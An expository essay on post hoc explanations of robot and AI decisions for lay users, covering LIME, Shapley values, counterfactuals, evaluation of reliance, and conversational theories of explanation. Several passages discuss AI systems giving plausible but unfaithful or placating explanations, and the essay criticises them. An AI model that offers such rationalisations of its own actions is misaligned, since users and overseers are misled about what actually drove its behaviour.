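# Post hoc explanations for lay users of robots and AI systems

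## What is a post hoc explanation, and how is one made?

A post hoc explanation is an account of a machine's decision or action that is produced outside the process that made the decision, usually afterwards. It is mostly for lay users, people who use a system or are affected by its decisions but have no training in how it works. In one example, a woman who has been in her job for two years applies to a bank for a £4,000 loan, and a computer program refuses her within a second. In another, a household robot carrying plates from the table to the kitchen stops halfway.

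The applicant and the robot's owner both want to know why the machine acted as it did. The machines contain the answer, but in a form that neither person can use. The lending program may hold thousands of numbers that it multiplies and adds, and the robot has a stream of distance readings, a map and a half-finished plan. Engineers therefore add a second process that produces a post hoc explanation, a sentence for the person such as "your time in your present job was too short" or "there is a chair in the way". The robot's explanation might also mention a belief and a goal, such as that it had registered a chair and had to deliver the plates unbroken. Researchers call this a reason explanation, which explains an action by the beliefs and goals on which the agent acted.

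### Explaining a machine and looking inside it

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, divided the ways of making a model intelligible into transparency ("how does the model work?") and post hoc interpretability ("what else can the model tell me?"). In the strictest form of transparency, a person could work through every step from the inputs and the model's settings to the result in reasonable time. Here, a transparent model is one simple enough for a person to read its decision rule, such as a short points table. A model's size matters more than its type, since, as Lipton pointed out, a very long list of rules or a deep decision tree can be harder to follow than a compact neural network.

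A simple model seems to need no separate explanation. Lundberg and Lee (2017) write in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* that "the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself". Most models in use are far more complex. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) trained a toy network with two layers of 20 artificial neurons to predict law students' first-year grades from three facts about each student, and even this network had 941 weights. Some researchers conclude that lenders and courts should use transparent models instead of opaque ones, but Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell concluded that a useful explanation need not show how the model works internally.

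Direct inspection means showing people the model itself, or a live display of its internal state, instead of an account of it. The amount of simplification varies. The robot's owner could look at the raw distance readings, several hundred numbers a second. A screen could turn those readings into a floor map with blocked squares in red. Or the robot could have a single lamp that lights when something is in its path. All three draw on the robot's actual state, but a designer chose which of many internal quantities the lamp would track and at what level it would light, so a display this simple can leave out as much as a one-sentence explanation does.

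Lipton wrote that his division is not absolute, and some techniques don't fit neatly on either side. A saliency map shades the parts of a picture that most affect an image classifier's output. A program computes the map from the network's own internals, yet Lipton classifies it as post hoc and warns that moving a single pixel may produce a very different map. Another borderline case is a chatbot's reasoning trace, the intermediate text a language model writes before its answer. The trace appears to show the process behind the answer, but only a test can establish whether the answer depends on it.

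### Faithful and plausible

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what produced the decision, and plausibility is how convincing and sensible it seems to the person who receives it. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) complained that researchers often conflate the two, and they explained why an account can have one without the other. If engineers train a text generator on explanations written by people and attach it to a classifier, the generator learns what human explanations sound like, but nothing in its training compares its sentences with what the classifier did. Lipton describes such a system, in which one model chose the moves in a game and another described the strategy in words learned from human players. Conversely, a printout of all 941 weights of the law-school network would be perfectly faithful, but no student would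 find it an explanation.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge an explanation's faithfulness by reading it carefully, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not have needed the explanation. They also argue that better decisions with an explanation do not show that it is faithful. They imagine a system that highlights words in a text as the supposed reasons for its answer. It highlights random meaningful words when the answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users soon make better decisions with these explanations than without them, because they learn to distrust the odd-looking ones, even though every explanation is false. The example is extreme, but the argument holds even if explanations have only a slight tendency to look better when the model is right.

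Researchers and designers disagree about whether explanations should aim to be plausible. Some designers of systems for everyday users regard plausibility as the proper aim, while *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) treats it as something the explainer has an incentive to produce, and calls its pursuit an ethical issue. Lipton warned that a program tuned to placate its users could learn to give misleading explanations, as colleges have done by attributing admissions to "leadership" or "originality" when the real basis was race or gender. Complete faithfulness is unattainable, because an explanation simpler than the model loses information and must differ from the model for some inputs. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore ask for a graded measure of whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given model, task or case. They want the same test applied to models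 advertised as interpretable by design, because that claim also needs to be checked.

### Four ways of making an explanation

An invented lender will serve to compare the main methods. Its program computes

score = 3 × years in job − 2 × loan in thousands + 10

and approves anyone who scores 12 or more. The applicant with two years in her job and a loan of 4 scores 6 − 8 + 10 = 8, and the program refuses her. A rule this short is a transparent model and hardly needs a post hoc explanation. Its merit here is that a reader can check each explanation against it.

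*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which imitates a complicated model in the neighbourhood of one case. The program breaks the case into pieces that a person can recognise, such as the words of a message or patches of a photograph. It makes many copies, each with a random selection of pieces missing, and runs the original model on every copy. It then fits a simple stand-in, a weighted sum of a few pieces, to the model's outputs, with copies closer to the original case counting more. The weights in that sum are the explanation. Formally, LIME looks for the stand-in g that minimises L(f, g, π) + Ω(g), where f is the original model, L measures how badly g imitates f, π sets how much each copy counts according to its closeness, and Ω is a penalty for complexity.

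The method can expose a bad model. Ribeiro and his co-authors applied it to a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" and correctly labelled 94 per cent of the messages held back from training. The explanation for one message rested on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" occurred in 22 per cent of the training messages, and 99 per cent of those were in the atheism group, so the classifier had learned a coincidental pattern in the message headers.

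LIME is designed only for local fidelity, so the stand-in should behave like the model near the case in question but may be quite wrong elsewhere. If the model is highly non-linear even close to the case, no weighted sum will be faithful. The choice of pieces also matters, because the presence or absence of patches cannot explain why a model classes sepia-toned photographs as "retro". The explanation can also vary because the copies are random. Ribeiro and colleagues thought the weighting made the method fairly robust to this sampling noise, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) found sources of uncertainty, including the sampling, that users should not overlook. None of these problems would arise with the invented lender, because its rule is already a weighted sum and a stand-in fitted to the raw numbers would recover the 3 and the −2.

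**Shapley values.** These come from the theory of cooperative games, where they divide a joint payoff among the players. Lundberg and Lee used them to divide a model's output among its inputs, under the name SHAP. The calculation starts from an average output, fills in the applicant's real values one at a time, and records how far each one moves the result. Since the order of filling in can make a difference, it averages over all orders. For input i, out of n inputs,

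φᵢ = Σ over S of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

Here S is each group of inputs that leaves out i, taken in turn, |S| is the number of inputs in the group, and f(S) is the expected output when the program has filled in only the inputs in S. The fraction with the factorials is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly the inputs in S come before i.

Suppose the lender's average applicant has 5 years in the job and wants a loan of 3, which gives a score of 15 − 6 + 10 = 19. Replacing the average employment with the refused applicant's lowers the score from 19 to 10, and then replacing the loan lowers it to 8. In the other order, the loan lowers the score from 19 to 17 and employment lowers it to 8. Either way, employment contributes −9 and the loan −2. For a weighted sum with independent inputs, each contribution equals the weight times the difference between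 the applicant's value and the average: 3 × (2 − 5) = −9 and −2 × (4 − 3) = −2.

This type of explanation, which gives the amount by which each input pushed the result up or down, is called a feature attribution. LIME also produces one. The advantage of the Shapley version is that its parts add up exactly (19 − 9 − 2 = 8). Lundberg and Lee showed that it is the only additive attribution that does this and meets two other conditions: an input missing from the case gets no credit, and an input whose contribution grows when the model changes never loses credit. Exact Shapley values take a lot of computation because the number of groups doubles with each added input, so practical programs estimate the values from a sample.

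The numbers also depend on whom the woman is compared with, which a lay user would hardly guess. If she is compared with somebody who only just passes, with 4 years in the job and a loan of 5, the attribution becomes −6 for employment and +2 for the loan, so the size of her loan now counts in her favour.

**Counterfactuals.** A counterfactual explanation gives a change in the inputs that would have changed the result. It fits the way an applicant is likely to put her question, "why was I refused rather than approved?", and an answer to a question of that form is a contrastive explanation. In the standard example from Wachter and colleagues, the lender informs an applicant that an income of £30,000 led to the refusal and that £45,000 would have brought an offer. To find such a statement, a program holds the model fixed and searches for an altered case x′ that minimises

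λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where y′ is the desired output and d is the distance between the altered case and the real one. The program raises λ step by step until the output comes close enough to the target.

The counterfactual a search finds depends largely on how the distance d is measured. In the law-school example, Wachter and her co-authors searched for changes that would give students an average predicted grade. With ordinary squared distance, and with race held to a valid value, one student's earlier grade average had to go from 2.7 to an impossible 8.4. When they instead divided each absolute change by how much that quantity typically varies between people and added up the results, the search left the grade average alone and raised only the entrance-test score. Searches using this distance tend to change few inputs, which keeps the explanation short. For both of the Black students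 in their table, the search also changed the student's race, which revealed that the prediction depended on it. However, a counterfactual that leaves race alone is not evidence that race played no part.

If the refused applicant asked for a loan of 2, her score would be 6 − 4 + 10 = 12, and she would pass. The counterfactual is therefore a smaller loan, although her employment accounts for most of the attribution. Both explanations are true because they use different comparisons. The attribution compares her with the average applicant, from whom she differs mainly in employment, while the counterfactual compares her score with the threshold, which she can reach by asking for less. She may decide to wait a few years if she reads the attribution, but may reapply the same afternoon if she reads the counterfactual.

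The loan of 2 is also only one of several counterfactuals. With the loan left at 4, three years and four months in the job would be enough. Which change is "smallest" depends on the units, and an applicant cannot lengthen her employment by tomorrow. *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han, 2020) therefore lets the designer attach a penalty to each change, so that the search prefers things a person can alter. The paper also defines a counterfactual slightly differently, as a test of whether the decision flips when a piece of evidence is removed, for instance by replacing it with the average. For the invented lender, replacing the applicant's employment with the average of 5 years would raise her score to 17 and flip the decision, but replacing her loan with the average of 3 would give only 10 and leave it unchanged. Two reasonable definitions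 of a counterfactual can therefore give the same applicant different explanations.

When inputs interact, an input can have a large attribution without affecting the decision. Fernández-Loría and his co-authors construct a score from three yes-or-no inputs, A₁ + A₂ + 10A₁A₃ + 10A₂A₃, with a positive decision at 1 or above. If all three inputs are present, the score is 22 and the Shapley values are 6, 6 and 10. The third input has the largest value, yet removing it never changes the decision, because the first two alone put the score above 1. Computing the values for the decision instead of the score correctly gives the third input zero. Even then, the same set of values can describe a rule where both remaining inputs must change to alter the decision and a rule where changing either is enough. They found a similar problem when they ran real applications from the lending platform Lending Club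 through a simulated lender. SHAP ranked the loan amount first for all four refusals they display, but that ranking could not show what would have led to approval. For the first of the four, their search found six separate counterfactuals.

**Similar past cases.** The last method shows the user earlier cases that the model treats as similar to the present one, rather than weights or hypothetical changes. The lender might show the applicant three previous customers with short employment and similar loans, and how those loans turned out. Similarity should be based on how the model itself compares cases. *Play MNIST For Me!* (Ford, Kenny and Keane, 2020) demonstrates one way to do this with a network that reads handwritten digits. A program extracted the weights the network gives to different features and used them to find the three most similar training images. If the network had misread a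 6 as a 0, the user saw three training images labelled 0 that looked rather like a 6.

Across two experiments with 349 people, such examples made the network's mistakes seem slightly more correct. In the first, the average rating for a wrong reading rose from 1.62 to 1.82 on a five-point scale. Ratings of correct readings did not reliably change, and neither did trust in the system. The effect is small, and participants could easily read the digits themselves, but the result suggests that an example can make an error understandable and also a little more acceptable.

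### How researchers judge an explanation

Much of the field does not test its explanations on people. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) searched a large database and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. They identified 128 of these, or 0.7 per cent, as having tested their explanations on people. The search relied on keywords in titles and abstracts and must have missed some studies, but even ten times as many would be only 7 per cent of the papers. Many of the evaluations they found only asked people whether they thought the system was explainable.

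A question of that sort measures perceived understanding, which is what people say they understand. *Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) presents a widely applicable questionnaire for it, with items such as "This explanation of how the [software, algorithm, tool] works is satisfying", and states that it records how far users *feel* they understand. Tested understanding is what people get right when someone questions them. It gives a view of their mental model, the picture of a system that they use to predict its behavior. The paper lists many ways to study mental models, including diagrams, thinking aloud and finding planted errors in an explanation. It recommends using more than one, because people overestimate their grasp of complicated systems and because different tests can give conflicting results. In one earlier study, good diagrams were not associated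 with good predictions, and in another, people controlled a simulated factory well while understanding it poorly.

The most direct test is to have people predict the system's next output. For example, one could ask the refused applicant whether the lender would accept someone with four years in a job and a loan of 5. (It would, narrowly.) The applicant couldn't work that out from either "−9 and −2" or "a loan of 2 would pass" alone. Jalali, Haslhofer and colleagues (2023), in *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods*, ran similar tests with LIME and SHAP on a model that sorted Boston apartments by price. In a trial run, some participants relied on their existing beliefs about crime rates and house prices instead of the explanation, so the researchers renamed the inputs F1 to F5. Without the original labels, people found SHAP harder to follow for apartments near the border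 between two price classes. All 46 participants had technical training, so the result is a poor guide to lay users, but renaming the inputs is a good precaution for any such test.

Trust ratings are popular but easy to misread. *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2021) argues that an explanation should raise trust only where the system deserves it, so a higher rating is not necessarily a success. Ratings are also a limited guide to behaviour. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's stated reliance on an AI system correlated at 0.425 with how often they followed its recommendations, so the ratings accounted for about 18 per cent of the variation in behaviour.

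Researchers study appropriate reliance, which means accepting a system's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Someone who agrees with correct advice may have already had the same answer, so *Explain To Decide* (2023) recommends recording each person's own answer before showing the advice. Researchers use the answers from before and after the advice to calculate two measures, which *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) describes, drawing on earlier work by Schemmer and others. Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which the person ends up right, out of those where the person was initially wrong and the advice was right. Relative self-reliance is the share in which the person keeps their answer, out of those where the person was initially right and the advice was wrong. For example, someone who switches to the right answer in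 15 of 20 cases of the first kind and keeps the right answer in 4 of 10 cases of the second kind scores 0.75 for relative AI reliance and 0.4 for relative self-reliance.

To judge an explanation's effect, researchers need to know both how often people accept correct advice and how often they resist wrong advice. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people whose explanations included examples accepted correct advice more often than people who saw only feature attributions, but resisted wrong advice less often than people who had no explanation. The margins of error were wide in both comparisons. Other researchers combine everything into a single score, and *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of these measures, finds little research on whether the different approaches agree or are valid across fields. A single score can make an explanation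 look more helpful than it is. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that written explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But when the advice was wrong, people corrected it 40.0 per cent of the time without an explanation and 37.7 per cent of the time with one, a difference well within chance. When a system is right more often than not, people can raise such a score simply by agreeing with the system more.

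## Which rules of everyday explanation should a machine follow?

A machine's designer can usually say many true things about a decision but has room for only one or two. People face the same kind of choice when they explain things to each other, and philosophers and psychologists have long studied how they make it. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2017) surveyed more than 250 publications from these fields. He complained that most researchers who build explanations for AI systems rely on their own intuition about what makes a good explanation. In his reading, everyday explanations are contrastive, selective and social, and seldom rest on probabilities.

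The household robot can show what this means in practice. Suppose it stops in front of a chair with the plates, its owner asks "Why have you stopped?", and its screen shows the following:

*Obstacle probability 0.87, cell 14-9. Clearance 0.52. Minimum with payload 0.60. Battery 62 per cent. Task suspended.*

Every item is true, but as an answer to her question it is nearly useless.

### Part of a causal history

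Explaining an event means giving some information about its causal history, as the philosopher David Lewis argued in *Causal Explanation*. That history is always too large to give in full, so a designer does nothing wrong merely by leaving most of it out. The causes of a car crash, for example, may include an icy road, a bald tyre, a drunk driver, a blind corner and an oncoming car, and each of these has causes of its own. One person may call the tyre "the cause" and another the drink without disagreeing about what happened, because each picks the cause that matters for their purpose.

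Lewis listed the ways in which an explanation can still be bad. It may be false, or say too little. It may be true only by luck, because the explainer had no good reason to believe it. It may tell the listener what she already knows, or concern a part of the causal history that she doesn't care about. It may fail to correct a mistaken belief she already had. It may also be so jumbled that she can't find what she needs, as the robot's screen clearly is. A text generator trained only to imitate human explanations will sometimes give the real cause, but only by luck, so on Lewis's account its explanation is still unsatisfactory.

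A questioner can use the words "rather than" to indicate which part of an event's causal history she wants. For example, Lewis visited Melbourne in 1979, rather than Oxford, Uppsala or Wellington, because Monash University invited him. He also liked places with good friends, good philosophy and plenty of trains, but that does not answer the question because it would equally have been a cause of a visit to any of the other cities. A contrastive explanation leaves out any cause that would also have been part of the alternative's history.

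A machine should find out which alternative the person has in mind and name only what explains why that didn't happen. If a robot's owner expected it to drive straight on, "There is a chair in the way" is a good answer. If she expected it to steer round the chair, that answer fails, because the chair would also have been a cause of the detour. She needs to hear "The gap beside the chair is too narrow for me with the plates."

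Loan decisions need to be explained with the same care. Miller reports that Van Bouwel and Weber distinguish three kinds of contrast: between two possible results, between two things, and between two times. The hypothetical lender gives a different answer for each. The applicant it refused had been in her job for two years, wanted a loan of 4,000, and scored 8, when 12 was enough for approval.

| Her question | What made the difference |
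|---|---|
| Why did the program refuse me rather than approve me? | A loan of 2 would have passed (6 − 4 + 10 = 12). |
| Why did it approve my neighbour, who has four years in his job and asked for 5? | His longer employment. His larger loan counted against him (12 − 10 + 10 = 12). |
| Why did it approve me last year, when I had one year in the job and asked for 0.5? | The size of the loan. Her employment has improved since then (3 − 1 + 10 = 12). |

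When people ask why something happened, they often don't say what alternative they have in mind, and Miller admits that this is hard for a machine. "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" may mean rather than leave it shut, rather than open the window, or rather than let Michael do it. "Because she was hot" answers only the first. If the machine reads the question as "rather than not", its answer would have to include every cause. It can instead ask the person which alternative they mean, or guess from where they are looking or from what was unusual about the event. Van Bouwel and Weber deny that every why-question has a hidden alternative. Someone who is just curious may want the full sequence of events that led to the outcome, and a designer who always supplies a contrast will not answer this person's question.

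### Explanation as conversation

Lewis thought the faults he listed were not specific to explanation, since they could equally occur when telling someone about Melbourne's tram network. Other writers give the exchange between explainer and listener a larger role. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) criticizes philosophers for being reluctant to learn from psychologists about this. The psychologist Denis Hilton had already based a theory on that exchange in *A conversational model of causal explanation* (1991).

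Hilton began with a problem that contrast alone does not solve, which is how people choose one cause to name when several conditions were necessary. A train would not have crashed if it had been slower or lighter, or if a rail had not been bent. If the train normally runs at that speed with that load, people name the bent rail and treat the rest as background. Hilton and Slugoski called this a focus on abnormal conditions. By this rule, a robot should mention what is unusual and leave out normal readings. It would leave out the battery level and say, "Someone has pulled the chair out, and the gap is now too narrow for me with the plates." To follow the rule, the robot needs a record of what is normal in that room.

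In Hilton's experiments, people could find an explanation less useful without finding it less true. In one story, a hammer hits a watch and the glass breaks, and the blow seems the obvious explanation. When people learned that the blow was part of a routine factory test, they rated the same explanation as less informative, less relevant and less good, but no less true. In another story, a factory worker with lung cancer blamed his workplace. When people learned that he smoked heavily and that cancer ran in his family, their belief in the explanation's truth fell as well. A low rating for a machine's explanation may therefore mean that people doubt it, or only that they didn't learn anything they needed from it.

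Hilton connected these judgements with the rules of cooperative conversation that the philosopher Paul Grice published in 1975. Under Grice's maxims, as Davies (2000) quotes them, speakers should be as informative as required and no more so (quantity), say nothing that they believe to be false or for which they "lack adequate evidence" (quality), be relevant (relation), and be brief and avoid obscurity and ambiguity (manner).

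Hilton applied the maxims to newspaper explanations of the Challenger space shuttle disaster. "Because of the cold weather" was true, but a reader could not see its relevance without knowing that rubber rings sealed the booster rockets and that cold makes rubber stiff. To inform a reader who already knew about the weather, an explanation had to mention the seals. Calling them "O-rings" would have been obscure to anyone who did not know the term. The maxim of quality also applied to what readers took the words to mean. For a time, investigators considered whether the blast at lift-off had blown ice into the shuttle's skin. A reader who thought "cold weather" referred to this theory, and did not believe it, would have called the explanation untrue.

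The robot's message needs several changes under these maxims:

- **Quantity.** If the owner is standing beside the chair, the robot can leave it out and mention only the gap. If she is in the next room, she needs both.
- **Quality.** If the sensors registered an obstacle but not what it was, the robot should say "something is in the way" and not "a chair".
- **Relation.** The battery and the name of the grid cell have no bearing on her question.
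- **Manner.** "Clearance 0.52, minimum with payload 0.60" becomes "The gap is about eight centimetres too narrow."

*Attribution in Conversational Context* describes experiments in which people explained the same event differently depending on what they believed the enquirer knew about it. Miller calls explanations social because explainers choose what to say according to what they think the other person believes. A machine needs at least a rough model of its listener to do the same.

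The maxims can also conflict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* points out that a speaker may have to choose between saying too little and saying something without enough evidence. The earliest reports on Challenger attributed the disaster to something about the booster rocket, which was very likely true but not very useful. As the reports became more precise, they became more useful but also easier to prove wrong. A robot that says only "I can't continue" is like the earliest reports, hard to prove wrong but not very useful.

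Hilton and two co-authors dealt with this by dividing explanation into two stages. The explainer first looks for the account most likely to be true, then fits it to the question and the listener. A machine could follow the same order, with one program establishing what produced the action and another choosing which of those facts to report. The second program could adapt its selection to the conversation but could not add new facts.

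Miller found that people are dissatisfied with a statistical generalisation unless it comes with an underlying cause. This is narrower than his slogan, "probabilities probably don't matter", and he accepts that truth and likelihood do matter. The robot's explanation is easy to fix, because a designer can remove "0.87" and keep the narrow gap. A loan decision is harder to explain. People find an answer like "Applicants like you default more often" unsatisfying, but a designer who replaces it with "people who change jobs often are unreliable" has invented a cause that the program never used. The honest causal answer, which concerns the decision and not the applicant's character, is that the program gives three points for each year in a job and she had two years.

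### Reasons for some actions, causes for others

Central to the psychologist Bertram Malle's theory, as Miller summarises it, is that people explaining behaviour first sort it into intended and unintended. For unintended behaviour, such as falling on ice, people give causes, and nobody asks for the person's reasons. For an intended action, such as choosing a book, they usually give reasons, in the form of beliefs and desires. They can also mention what lay behind those reasons or what enabled the action to succeed, such as skill. *Towards Explainable Goal Recognition Using Weight of Evidence (WoE)* (2024) lists unconscious motives, emotions and cultural influences among the factors that can lie behind reasons.

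A robot that follows this theory has to determine whether its behaviour was deliberate before explaining it. If its planner chose to stop, the robot can give a reason: "I have to get the plates to the kitchen unbroken, and the gap looks too narrow." If a wheel has jammed, it should give a cause: "My left wheel is stuck." Showing an error code after a deliberate stop would make a sensible precaution look like a breakdown. Saying "I decided to wait here" when a wheel has jammed would be worse, because it would present a fault as a choice.

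The theory also affects how much of a reason a robot should give. Miller cites work by Kashima and others in which desires took precedence over beliefs, and people left out beliefs that were already clear to the listener. Hilton describes a related result about explaining why a man stopped at a restaurant. "He was hungry" was more informative than "he had money in his pocket", but the money became more informative once people knew that he was hungry. A visitor who has never seen the robot may therefore need to hear about the plates and the kitchen, while the owner, who gave it the job, needs to hear only what they don't already know.

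With a lending program, it is less clear whose reasons an explanation should give. Miller mentions the philosopher Daniel Dennett's point that "why?" can mean either "how come?" or "what for?". Planets are round because of physics, while ball bearings are round because their designers wanted something that rolls. The answer to "How come you refused me?" is in the program, where 8 is less than 12, but only the company can answer "What do you count my years in the job for?", because somebody there decided to count them and set the pass mark. "The system felt that your employment was too short" confuses the two questions. It gives the program a reason it never had and leaves out the people who made the rule.

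### Is a plausible story enough?

These rules are mostly about what to leave out, and they give designers considerable freedom. Papagni and Koeszegi (2022) argue in *Challenges and solutions for trustworthy explainable robots* that designers should use this freedom to make explanations plausible. They regard plausibility as the key criterion and ultimate goal of an explanation for people without training.

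They draw on the American philosopher Charles Peirce's account of abduction, or reasoning from effects back to causes. Someone meets a surprising fact, sees that it would be expected if a certain hypothesis were true, and so has reason to suspect that the hypothesis is true. A rival hypothesis may still explain the fact better. They also use the work of Karl Weick, who studied how people make sense of events together and held that this process "is driven by plausibility rather than accuracy". On this view, people look for a story that could be true and lets them carry on.

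Papagni and Koeszegi also argue that explanations are always incomplete approximations, which their earlier article, *Understandable and trustworthy explainable robots* (2020), treated as one of the field's main problems. Researchers have no generally accepted principle for choosing which causes to mention, and they disagree even about whether an explanation should be simple. Papagni and Koeszegi therefore leave these choices to the people and robots involved. An explanation succeeds when both parties, in that situation, accept it as a satisfying account of the most likely causes. A library robot that recommends a book might show the reader how her past loans and other readers' reviews affected the recommendation, and she could then accept or reject the account. A rescue robot would have to be much briefer. *Clarity in Complexity* (2025) similarly describes explainability as a process that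 people and machines share.

Papagni and Koeszegi's position gives some weight to truth, since it refers to likely causes, and they acknowledge that an explanation can make sense to the user and still have wrong premises. But their criterion does little to prevent this. A robot is not an independent judge of plausibility, so in practice the parties agree whenever the user accepts the explanation, and Jacovi and Goldberg had already argued that users cannot tell from an explanation whether it is faithful. Abduction is also a method for someone who can't see the cause. The owner has to guess why the robot stopped, but the robot may have a record of why, in which case it doesn't need to offer her a good guess.

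Miller went further than Papagni and Koeszegi in one passage, writing that if the purpose is to create trust, persuading the user might sometimes count as "more important than actually transferring the true cause". Lewis had already rejected this idea. He imagined a listener who is satisfied only by explanations that reveal a CIA plot. If the CIA had nothing to do with the event, a good explainer says so, and "telling him what he hopes to hear is not even a merit". Lewis thought an explainer deserves credit for addressing the question the listener cares about, which a true answer can do.

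*Explaining in Time* (Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2021) calls rationalisations constructed after the event "highly problematic for social robots". It argues that an explanation should accurately represent what caused the action, its purpose and the social norms the system took into account. The main reason it gives is that people act on a robot's explanation while the robot is still beside them. An explanation of what the robot has just done also carries an implicit commitment about what it will do next. If the household robot says the gap was too narrow when its wheel had actually jammed, the owner will move the chair and expect the robot to drive on.

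Arnold and colleagues discuss a patrol robot near Los Angeles that advised people on a boardwalk not to litter. When a fight broke out, a bystander pressed its buttons to call the police, but the buttons did not do that, and the robot continued its patrol. Arnold and colleagues suggest that the robot could have stated its role and rules, and said that only an authorised city official could redirect it. A soothing sentence unrelated to its design would have wasted the bystander's time.

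They also show how a robot could have something accurate to report. In their example, a robot goes shopping with enough money for a pair of glasses or a watch, but not both. Its designers write its objectives in a logic of time:

∀x . F( holding(x) ∧ leftStore )

∀x . G ¬( holding(x) ∧ ¬bought(x) ∧ leftStore )

F means "now or at some later time" and G means "now and always". The first line requires the robot to leave the shop with as many of the objects as it can. The second, which has higher priority, forbids it to leave with anything it has not bought, so no number of extra objects can justify breaking that rule. Leaving with both objects would break the second rule, while leaving with one breaks only the first, so the robot buys one and leaves. If its owner asks why it did not bring the watch as well, the answer comes from the rules that produced the action. The robot could not pay for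 both objects, and it must not take what it has not paid for.

The program still gives this explanation after the event. It differs from a rationalisation because its content comes from the same rules as the decision, so the dispute is really about the source of an explanation rather than its timing. However, somebody has to write the rules down in advance, and a network that has learned from examples contains no such rules. Arnold and colleagues also concede that their program must become considerably more efficient before it can keep up with real conversations.

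Papagni and Koeszegi argue that users must be able to question an explanation, because it can be plausible but false. Their model of an explanatory dialogue includes an "examination phase", in which the user can look for inconsistencies and errors in the robot's account.

Questioning helps when the user can check the answers against something else. Suppose the wheel has jammed, but a program trained only to sound convincing gives the gap as the reason. The owner can ask how wide the gap is, hear "52 centimetres", and fetch a tape measure. The loan applicant has nothing to measure if she asks why her employment mattered so much, and the same program can easily produce a second plausible sentence that agrees with the first. Her questions can uncover an error only if the answers come from the decision process, for example if the lender runs its model again when she asks "What if I had asked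 for 2?" The examination phase therefore works only with the kind of accurate connection that Arnold and colleagues demand.

People must also use the opportunity to ask questions. Papagni and Koeszegi report a study in which people worked seven times with a virtual assistant that recommended passages to read before a quiz. After a wrong recommendation, trust recovered significantly faster if the assistant gave an explanation. Explanations helped even though participants did not always open them, and the interviews suggested that just having them available made the system seem more transparent. If a button for asking questions has the same effect, it could raise trust in a false explanation that nobody examines.

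A user's satisfaction is not evidence that the examination has worked, either. Papagni and Koeszegi hope that dialogue will correct people's tendency to overestimate their own understanding. One proposal is for the machine to test the user's understanding, but the user may feel interrogated. A dialogue model by Madumal and others avoids this by accepting the user's statement that she has understood, but that measures only perceived understanding. Experiments are needed to determine whether dialogue systems improve understanding when it is tested.

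Plausibility is a sensible way to choose among true explanations, since a true explanation is of little use if nobody can follow or believe it. But it is a poor test of whether an explanation is good enough to give, because it cannot distinguish a robot that stopped because of the gap from one that stopped for another reason and only cites the gap.

### Do human rules apply to machines?

Most of the studies behind these rules examine how people explain physical events or one another's behaviour. Applying the rules to machines depends on a further argument. Maartje de Graaf and Malle argued in 2017 that people attribute human-like traits to artificial agents and so will expect these agents to explain themselves as people do. De Graaf and Malle conclude, in a passage that Papagni and Koeszegi quote, that robots "must be able to distinguish intentional from unintentional behaviors" and explain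 the intentional ones with reasons.

The first step, that people tend to see minds in machines, has good support. In 1944 the psychologists Heider and Simmel showed people a film of two triangles and a circle moving, and the viewers described the shapes as having intentions, emotions and personalities. Dennett argued that treating a chess computer as if it had beliefs and desires is also practical, because predicting its moves from its design would be too difficult. *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior* (2024) reports a similar result for self-driving cars. But this habit does not show that a machine should encourage it, because an explanation that gives a robot's reasons can seem plausible to people without being true of the robot.

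An idea from the study of self-driving cars helps to separate the two. A purpose explains behaviour well because it holds when circumstances change. Someone who intends to drive home will take another route if the usual one is closed. This suggests a test for explanations that cite a robot's goals, which can be applied without deciding whether the robot has a mind. If the household robot would go through the same gap without the plates, and would go through the hall if the door were open, then "I have to get the plates there unbroken" gives its owner true information about what it will do. If the robot stops at every obstacle whatever it is carrying, the same sentence is false, even if it sounds natural.

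Critics worry about what else the language of minds suggests. Arnold and colleagues ask whether a robot may properly say that it is "helping" when it has no concept of help and its program doesn't even represent helping. They find a phrase such as "I'm just trying to help" crass and manipulative if the norm of helping played no part in the robot's choice. They demand a standard that the system can account for, such as a rule against giving answers during a test. This would permit goal language in many cases but rule out expressions of concern that correspond to nothing in the machine.

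Papagni and Koeszegi share some of these doubts, although they favour human-like dialogue. They note that interpreting a robot's behaviour in mental terms is sometimes a mistake, which users then have to work to correct. They want robots to make clear whether an event had intentional reasons or mechanical causes, and to help people switch between the two kinds of explanation. In the introduction to the collection that includes Papagni and Koeszegi's chapter, Koeszegi and Vincze ask whether it is ethical to design devices that prompt people to trust them and form relationships with them. *Toward an Interaction-Centered Approach to Robot Trustworthiness* (2025) proposes that trust is justified when a robot's actual capabilities meet people's expectations and it communicates enough for them to understand its behaviour. A robot that talks like a considerate person raises those expectations without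 necessarily getting better at tasks such as noticing a child behind a chair.

Talk of intentions can affect blame as well. Miller describes an experiment by the philosopher Joshua Knobe about a company chairman who starts a profitable programme and says he does not care about its effect on the environment. When the programme harmed the environment, 82 per cent of people said the chairman had harmed it intentionally, but when it helped the environment, only 23 per cent said he had helped it intentionally. If people judge robots in the same way, a robot that speaks of its goals and then injures someone may seem to have done so intentionally, and the company that chose its rules may receive less of the blame.

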